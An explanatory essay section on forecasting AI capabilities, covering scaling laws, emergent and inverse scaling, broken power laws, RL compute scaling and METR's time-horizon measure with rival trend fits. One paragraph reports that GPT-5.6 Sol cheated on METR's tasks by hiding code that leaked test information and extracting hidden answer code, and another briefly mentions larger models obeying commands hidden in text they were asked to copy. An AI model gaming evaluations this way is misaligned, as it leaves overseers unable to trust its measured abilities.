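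### GPT-4 as a test

Most scaling laws describe models that already exist, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes predictions that the company made before it knew the results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from its training data. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

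OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows an accurate prediction for one group. According to OpenAI, its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which scores had fallen across several successively larger models before GPT-4 did well.

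Few forecasts succeed this far beyond their data, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4 and chose to predict loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures. The report gives neither the size of the prediction error nor GPT-4's compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The forecast also covers only one model from one company, and other companies may not have published their failures.

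### Smooth loss and abrupt scores

For HumanEval, OpenAI fitted its curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate and not to the pass rate itself. An example shows why. Suppose a test question has a 20-token answer, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. Suppose also that the loss on those tokens halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The probability of producing the whole answer is then e^(−20 × loss):

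| Compute | Loss per token | Typical probability per token | Probability of whole answer | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% | −16 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% | −8 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% | −4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% | −2 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% | −1 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% | −0.5 |

On a test of 100 such questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero and the third about 2. A forecaster who saw only these three scores would have little reason to expect the largest model to score 61. Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems absent in small models and appears in larger ones. Here the apparent jump comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, because each token prediction improves smoothly. The logarithm in the last column halves at every step, so a power law can describe it.

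Measuring that logarithm takes many attempts when success is rare. The second model in the table would need about 3,000 attempts to get one correct answer. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

The example shows that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but other jumps may have other causes. Users also experience the sudden rise, since a program with one wrong token may not run. Someone who wants to know when a model will become useful eventually has to predict the abrupt score, even if they predict a smoother quantity first.

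That method is less reliable than the GPT-4 result might suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task scores relate to loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Differences in training text can also make models with equal compute perform differently on a task, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out.

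Results are better in controlled settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws when researchers kept the training method fixed. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from compute and the length of the text given to the model, and reports that its formula holds over three orders of magnitude in training compute.

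*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the records of many published models. The network predicts how a new model's accuracy curve will continue. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a logistic curve. Because the network learns its prior from earlier curves, it should work best for tasks that behave like the ones on record.

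### Scores that fall and then rise

Hindsight Neglect, the task that GPT-4 unexpectedly solved, was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners among 99 submissions. They tested models from several companies, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time.

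In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the final question, someone accepts a 94 percent chance of losing 50 dollars for a 6 percent chance of winning 5, and happens to win. The correct answer is that this was a bad decision, but many of the larger models answered according to the outcome.

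Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated all eleven tasks with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Scores on six tasks fell and then rose, scores on four still got worse, and one task improved throughout. Three of the tasks show how different the curves were (accuracy in percent, with compute in units of 10^21 FLOP):

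| Task | Compute 0.24 | Compute 37 | Compute 290 | Compute 2,530 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Negated questions | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Redefined symbols | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

A forecaster with only the first two results for Hindsight Neglect would have seen accuracy fall by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through those results would have reached zero at less compute than the largest model used. Even a fully damped forecast, which repeats the last score, would have been 68 points too low. Participants in the learning experiments, by contrast, had seen their curves turn before they had to continue them.

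Wei and colleagues suggest that tasks on which accuracy falls and then recovers as models grow contain a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of asking what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The smallest models cannot handle the format and answer at random, so they are right about half the time. Somewhat larger models associate "beagle" with "dog" but fail to account for the word "not", so they choose the wrong option with high confidence. Models that can also process the negation answer correctly.

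Simple arithmetic reproduces the shape of the curve. If guesses are right half the time, a model that falls for the distractor on 60 percent of questions and guesses on the rest scores 20 percent. A larger model that solves the real task on 85 percent of questions, falls for the distractor on 10 percent and guesses on 5 percent scores 87.5 percent. As long as no model can do the real task, the falling scores measure only how often models fall for the distractor, so forecasters can't use them to predict when the ability to do the real task will appear.

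Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but they found that adding a single solved example to the prompt turned the four worsening curves into U-shaped or flat ones. This fits the explanation, because an example helps show the model which task to perform, but examples could also help in other ways.

Some of the recoveries are also weak. Each curve includes only four PaLM models, so a U-shape may depend on a single data point. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including the negated questions, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. On another, a logic task, the correct answer was always "yes", so bias toward one word could alone move a model's score between 0 and 100 percent.

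Knowing about distractors would have helped a forecaster see that performance might recover, but not predict when. McKenzie and colleagues think recovery is plausible for tasks with distractors or misleading examples, but harder to predict for tasks where models imitate errors in their training texts or repeat memorized phrases. GPT-4 still scored below chance on a task that asked for an unusual ending to a famous quotation.

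Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In one contest task, models had to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying commands hidden in them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then declined, apparently because larger models were better at following instructions, including the hidden ones. A forecaster with data only from below that point would have expected further improvement.

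*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters consistently beat models with at least 70 billion. The smaller models averaged 66 percent on these problems and the larger ones 42 percent. The gap is this large partly because the researchers picked problems on which small models did better. The share of problems they picked, about 8 percent, is a better measure of how common such reversals are.

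### Broken scaling laws

An ordinary power law only ever rises or only ever falls, so it cannot fit any of these turns. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose joining several power laws smoothly. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf)

Here y is the measured performance and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The break lies at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Far below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, which leaves the ordinary power law a + b × x^(−c). Far above d, the exponent changes from c to c + g. If y is an error rate and c + g is negative, the error falls before the break and rises after it. Each additional bracket of this form adds another break.

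Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to results at smaller scales (for image tasks, smaller amounts of training data) and predicting those at larger scales. This formula predicted best on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14 percent of either. They acknowledge that a curve with enough breaks can fit almost anything, but find that a few usually suffice. In most of their tests, however, the points used for fitting already lay around a break, so the results mainly show that the formula can continue a bend that has begun.

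A break that lies well beyond the data leaves almost no trace in it. Take a fairly sharp break with f = 0.2 and g = 0.3, and compare the curve's height above its limit a with and without the break:

| Position | Effect of the break |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the way to the break (x = d/10) | Less than one part in a million |
| At the break (x = d) | 4% lower |
| Ten times beyond it (x = 10d) | 50% lower |

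With g = −0.3, the height at x = 10d would double instead. Realistic measurements up to x = d/10 could not distinguish these two cases from each other or from a curve without a break. A fitting program would still return values for d and g, but they would reflect its starting point and the noise in the data. More gradual breaks produce earlier signs, but these are also faint.

Forecasters can instead treat possible breaks as a source of uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of fitting a single best curve and extrapolates with a Bayesian method. A Bayesian forecast can give a wide range where breaks are plausible, but the width then depends on how common breaks are under the forecaster's prior.

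### When another input drives progress

The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann describe pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to the compute used for reinforcement learning.

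*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a sigmoid, since accuracy has a ceiling:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C the compute, M the compute at which the score is halfway to the ceiling, and B the steepness. The researchers began most of their fits only after about 1,500 hours of processor time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Some researchers prefer the line because few runs last long enough to reach the plateau. The curve and the line both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99.

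An invented case with R₀ = 20, A = 80, B = 1 and M = 10,000 hours shows how little such a fit settles:

| Processor hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 40,000 | 68 | 70 |
| 160,000 | 76 | 90 |
| 640,000 | 79 | 110 |

If the data end at 20,000 hours, the two curves are still close at 40,000 hours but then separate, and the straight line eventually passes 100 percent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that extrapolating to as much as twice the compute was highly reliable for mathematics but more variable for coding and planning. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by extrapolating across at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

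Developers can also spend more inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to answer a question, for example by having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. When Wei and colleagues gave the largest PaLM model one solved example of a negated question, it scored 62 percent. When the example included written reasoning, which the model then imitated, it scored 89 percent with the same training compute. The dip at medium size also disappeared, so a change in how people use models can alter the shape of a scaling curve.

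These alternatives matter because pretraining brings diminishing returns. At 20 tokens per parameter, the re-estimated formula gives a loss of 1.91 for 10^25 FLOP and 1.86 for 10^27. A hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.05, although even a drop that small could noticeably improve some task scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers train some small models on far more data than the optimal ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run.

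A forecaster who missed such a change would probably have overestimated GPT-5's training compute. The earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on expanding post-training on a smaller model. The exact figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary.

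The pretraining law may still have held. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for its pretraining compute. This is only a rough check, because it compares models from two companies. If it is right, a forecaster could have had a law that was accurate for GPT-4.5 and still have been wrong about GPT-5, by assuming more pretraining compute than OpenAI used.

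A dated forecast therefore needs a projection of the scaling law's input as well as the law itself. Total spending on computing is a poor substitute for that input. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training released models or answering users. Forecasters can avoid choosing an input by plotting capability against calendar time. But this trend combines the effects of pretraining, post-training, inference and better methods, so forecasters cannot tell from it which of them is about to slow down.

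## METR's time horizon: from task results to a doubling time

The best-known measure for tracking AI capability over time is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced in March 2025. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and works out the task length, in human time, at which a system fails half the time.

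### From attempts to a horizon

METR's task set from January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the human times come from. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. These people see the task for the first time, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who already knows the project. METR couldn't get usable times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on expert estimates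 instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data.

An AI system usually attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve that falls from almost certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. In one form, the probability of success on a task of human length t is

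p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other probability:

horizon at probability p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and METR's results for it imply a β of roughly 0.6. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only a tenth as long, about 71 minutes:

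| Human time for the task | 1 minute | 71 minutes | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 98% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 40% |

The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, some of which an AI system solves every time and some of which it never solves. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is thus an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system. The horizon also refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

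### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line through the systems that were the best at the time of their release:

log₂ h = a + release date/d

The doubling time, d, can be estimated roughly from two systems. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon grew 61-fold, or by 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

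The slope depends heavily on where the data start. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gives doubling times for three periods. The table projects each one from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
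|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours | 14 months |

The choice of period changes the one-year forecast by a factor of almost 5 and the two-year forecast by a factor of 23. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about 4.3, which is nearly as large as the difference between the one-year forecasts. But an error in the starting point does not compound over time, as an error in the slope does.

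The shorter doubling times in recent data suggest that growth has sped up, but they are based on fewer systems. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and none for the one since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. Tenfold growth means a doubling time of 110 days, while METR's 88.6 days would mean 17-fold growth, so people can fit noticeably different slopes to the same recent data.

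The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the period. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the current 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The change lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. With the old values for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two-point calculation above would have given 6.2 months instead of 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so show a slightly different trend. The figure for 2019 onwards mixes both sets, because METR did not re-test the systems from before 2023.

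### A change of slope in 2024

Progress has also sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. Its points don't correspond to anything as familiar as hours of work, but it can cover more tests than METR's task set. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024. The best score has since grown about 90 percent faster than before, at roughly 15 points a year. On METR's data, the slope since 2024 is 2.2 times the slope since 2019.

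Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on several measures and links this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in late 2024, so either the April date is a few months too early or something else had already begun to speed up progress. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR's tasks all have checkable results, so the agreement between the two measures is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

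More recent data suggest another change of slope. In a November 2026 report on Anthropic's internal research, METR used the company's own version of the index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could instead see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. An earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A slow baseline would make a return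 to normal progress look like an acceleration.

### Near the top of the task set

METR can estimate a horizon well only if it has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people successfully on only five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set a firm upper limit. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

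With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on how METR fits the curve. Until March 2026, METR's program included a penalty that favoured small values of β and so made the curves too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, so the strongest systems' horizons were overstated. Correcting this reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The values in the projection table predate the correction.

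Alexander Barry of METR then examined other choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives gave:

| Calculation | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Same β for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
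| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out published tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because it counts more successes for Opus 4.6 but gives it a shorter 50 percent horizon. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50 percent horizon falls to nine hours and the 80 percent horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

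Leaving out the published tasks matters because an AI system might have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of the difference comes from four machine-learning tasks, which Opus 4.5 solved in at most 50 percent of its attempts and Opus 4.6 solved in 86 to 100 percent. Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

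Barry is least sure about how to handle errors in the human times. He estimates that four in five of the experts' figures are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest listed times are probably too high, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. To correct for this, Barry added artificial errors to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to the case without errors. The result is uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent.

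All these alternatives lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, though it stays within METR's wide interval. Most of them affect older systems much less, so they would make the recent trend less steep. Reducing the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes two thirds of a doubling, or about two months of progress at the fastest of the three rates.

The next system went beyond what the task set could measure. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had tested the model in March, four months after Opus 4.5 came out. Growth from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at the fastest of the three rates would have reached about 14 hours by then. The 16-hour lower limit is therefore consistent with fast growth but doesn't establish the rate.

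Cheating made it difficult to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score the task. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR can count such attempts as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out. The estimated horizon depended so heavily on this choice that METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust.

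### Why the slope is steadier than the points

An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were twice the true value, every horizon would also double, and the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but individual horizons changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

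The doubling time is less reliable if the errors differ between short and long tasks. If METR assigned its most skilled people to the hardest tasks, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which would lower the measured horizons of the newest systems and make growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this. If experts overestimated how long the long tasks take, growth would look too fast. Since METR estimated the length of most tasks over eight hours, either error could distort the apparent acceleration in recent years.

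### Equal multiples, unequal gains

A straight line on METR's chart invites the reading that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, they let the data determine the relationship, f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

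An invented example shows how this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose the ability of AI systems rises by one unit every four months. Each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. The horizon then doubles every month within that range and every four months outside it. Someone who fitted a line to the fast stretch would expect the horizon to grow 4,096-fold in the year after it, but the horizon would grow only 8-fold.

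METR's published trend does not contain such a jump, because its logistic curve assumes a steady relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time across the whole task set. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where the times on its axis are wrong. The correction mainly affects systems from GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

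Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR has observed, and their objection matters more for extrapolation. No task in the set exceeds 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If it rises more slowly, the horizon could shoot up even if ability improves no faster than before. If it rises more steeply, the horizon could stall while AI systems keep improving.

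### Longer tasks in late 2026

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but AI systems do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

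In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the tech writer Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the most capable recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months. Astra came out in September 2026, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. For that date, the three rates in the projection table give horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. A 40-hour week is closest to the 49 hours given by the fastest rate, so a forecaster who had used only the data since 2024 would have done best. This is a loose test because the figure is second-hand and rounded, the tasks have changed, and Opus 4.5's horizon was already uncertain by a factor of two.

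Horizons for everyday research work seem to be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's logistic formula to these figures gives a 50 percent horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, with a doubling time of about five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. These values are very rough, especially at 80 percent, because each month has only two task lengths, both above two hours. They are consistent with Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 percent horizon for OpenAI's real work has grown far more slowly than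 extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The kind of work may also matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those involving launching one.

### What METR claims for the trend

In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original METR paper, defends the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, but not the exact horizon of any one system. He says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also limits the claim to software and research tasks. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

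Large errors in individual horizons have little effect on the long-run slope because it covers such a wide range. Kwa notes that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, the earliest system on the chart, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. A line from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 163 days in the first case and 196 in the second. A sixfold error therefore makes a difference of only 17 percent, and METR's fit reduces it further by using the systems in between. The slope since 2024 is more sensitive to such errors because it covers fewer doublings, many of them where the task set is weakest.

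Even a well-measured average growth rate may not give the best forecast. Kwa writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, while the long-run trend would have predicted about 2.5-fold growth. The paper extended that trend to a one-month horizon in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, the same growth rate leads to a one-month horizon in mid-2028.

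## Exponential, levelling off or accelerating: rival curves for the time horizon

METR extends its trend as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which assumes that horizons will keep growing exponentially. Other people have fitted different curves to the same results. Some of these curves imply that growth should already have slowed, while others imply that the horizon becomes infinite within a few years.

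### Four shapes for the same results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, is a re-analysis of METR's results that covers AI systems up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR estimates the horizons first and then fits a line through them, whereas the re-analysis does both in one step, with a method that educational testers use for exams. In this method, the gap between an AI system's ability and a task's difficulty determines the chance of success. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

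The re-analysis tried four curves for ability over time. If ability follows a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, and if it follows a quadratic curve, the horizon grows superexponentially. A power law can bend upward or downward, and a sigmoid levels off.

All four curve shapes fitted the data about equally well. The main measure, ELPD-LOO, estimates how well a model predicts each result from all the others. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives those results, and the totals for the four shapes differed by at most about 6 points. The average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) was 0.067 for every shape, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50 percent.

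The forecasts for 50 percent horizons differ much more:

| Shape | One-month horizon | 95% range | 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
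| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The exponential and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months on when the horizon will reach one month, and by 31 months on when it will reach 125 years, a level some forecasters link to fully automated coding. The horizon doubles about 10.5 times between those two levels, with each doubling taking 4.3 months on the exponential curve and an average of 2.4 months on the quadratic. The true uncertainty ranges should be wider than those in the re-analysis, because it treated the human task times as exact.

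Thomas Kwa of METR replied that older data might help distinguish between the shapes. METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he expected most of the alternatives to fit the early years badly. He guessed that an exponential and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit best over the whole period. The re-analysis then refitted all four shapes to the full data, and the largest gap shrank to about 3 points. But the extra years revealed a kink in the trend around the first half of 2024, which no single smooth curve follows well.

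Another candidate is two straight lines that meet at a break. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, fitted this model and found a break in early 2024, with a much steeper slope after it. In a weighted combination of its predictions with those of a single straight line, the broken line received 64 percent of the weight, which Korenblit regards as only a slight preference. The broken line implies that growth since the break has again been exponential, at a faster rate. It gives forecasters no reason to expect further acceleration, but it does not explain the break, so it cannot rule out another one.

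### Hard tasks and the 80 percent horizon

The re-analysis also claimed that METR overstates 80 percent horizons by roughly a factor of ten. This claim depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the fitted model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian also found signs of large differences in difficulty. In 83 percent of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas METR's type of curve would predict only about 60 percent if it gave the right probability for each task and the attempts were independent.

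Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can shorten the 80 percent horizon without changing the 50 percent horizon. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but half the tasks of that length are easier and half are harder. If it solves 99 percent of the easier tasks and 17 percent of the harder ones, its overall success rate is 58 percent, so it would need shorter tasks to reach 80 percent. At the length where it succeeds 50 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty, the same differences give success rates of 95 and 5 percent, which still average 50 percent.

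Kwa answered that METR's curve already partly allows for this, because METR fits it to results from both easy and hard tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives an 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes. The re-analysis gives 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for all tasks together. Its author conceded that METR's figure does not describe a task of average difficulty, but doubted that it properly averages over all tasks either.

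Alexander Barry of METR had built a similar model that gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. He suspects that the re-analysis treats errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty, since only about 60 percent of the experts' estimates are within a factor of three of the time people actually need. The tenfold overstatement is therefore doubtful.

The forecast dates depend about as much on how the horizon is defined as on the shape of the curve. Under the exponential, the 80 percent horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and in October 2030 for all tasks together. Under the quadratic curve, the corresponding dates are February 2028 and January 2029.

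### A sigmoid that should have slowed in 2025

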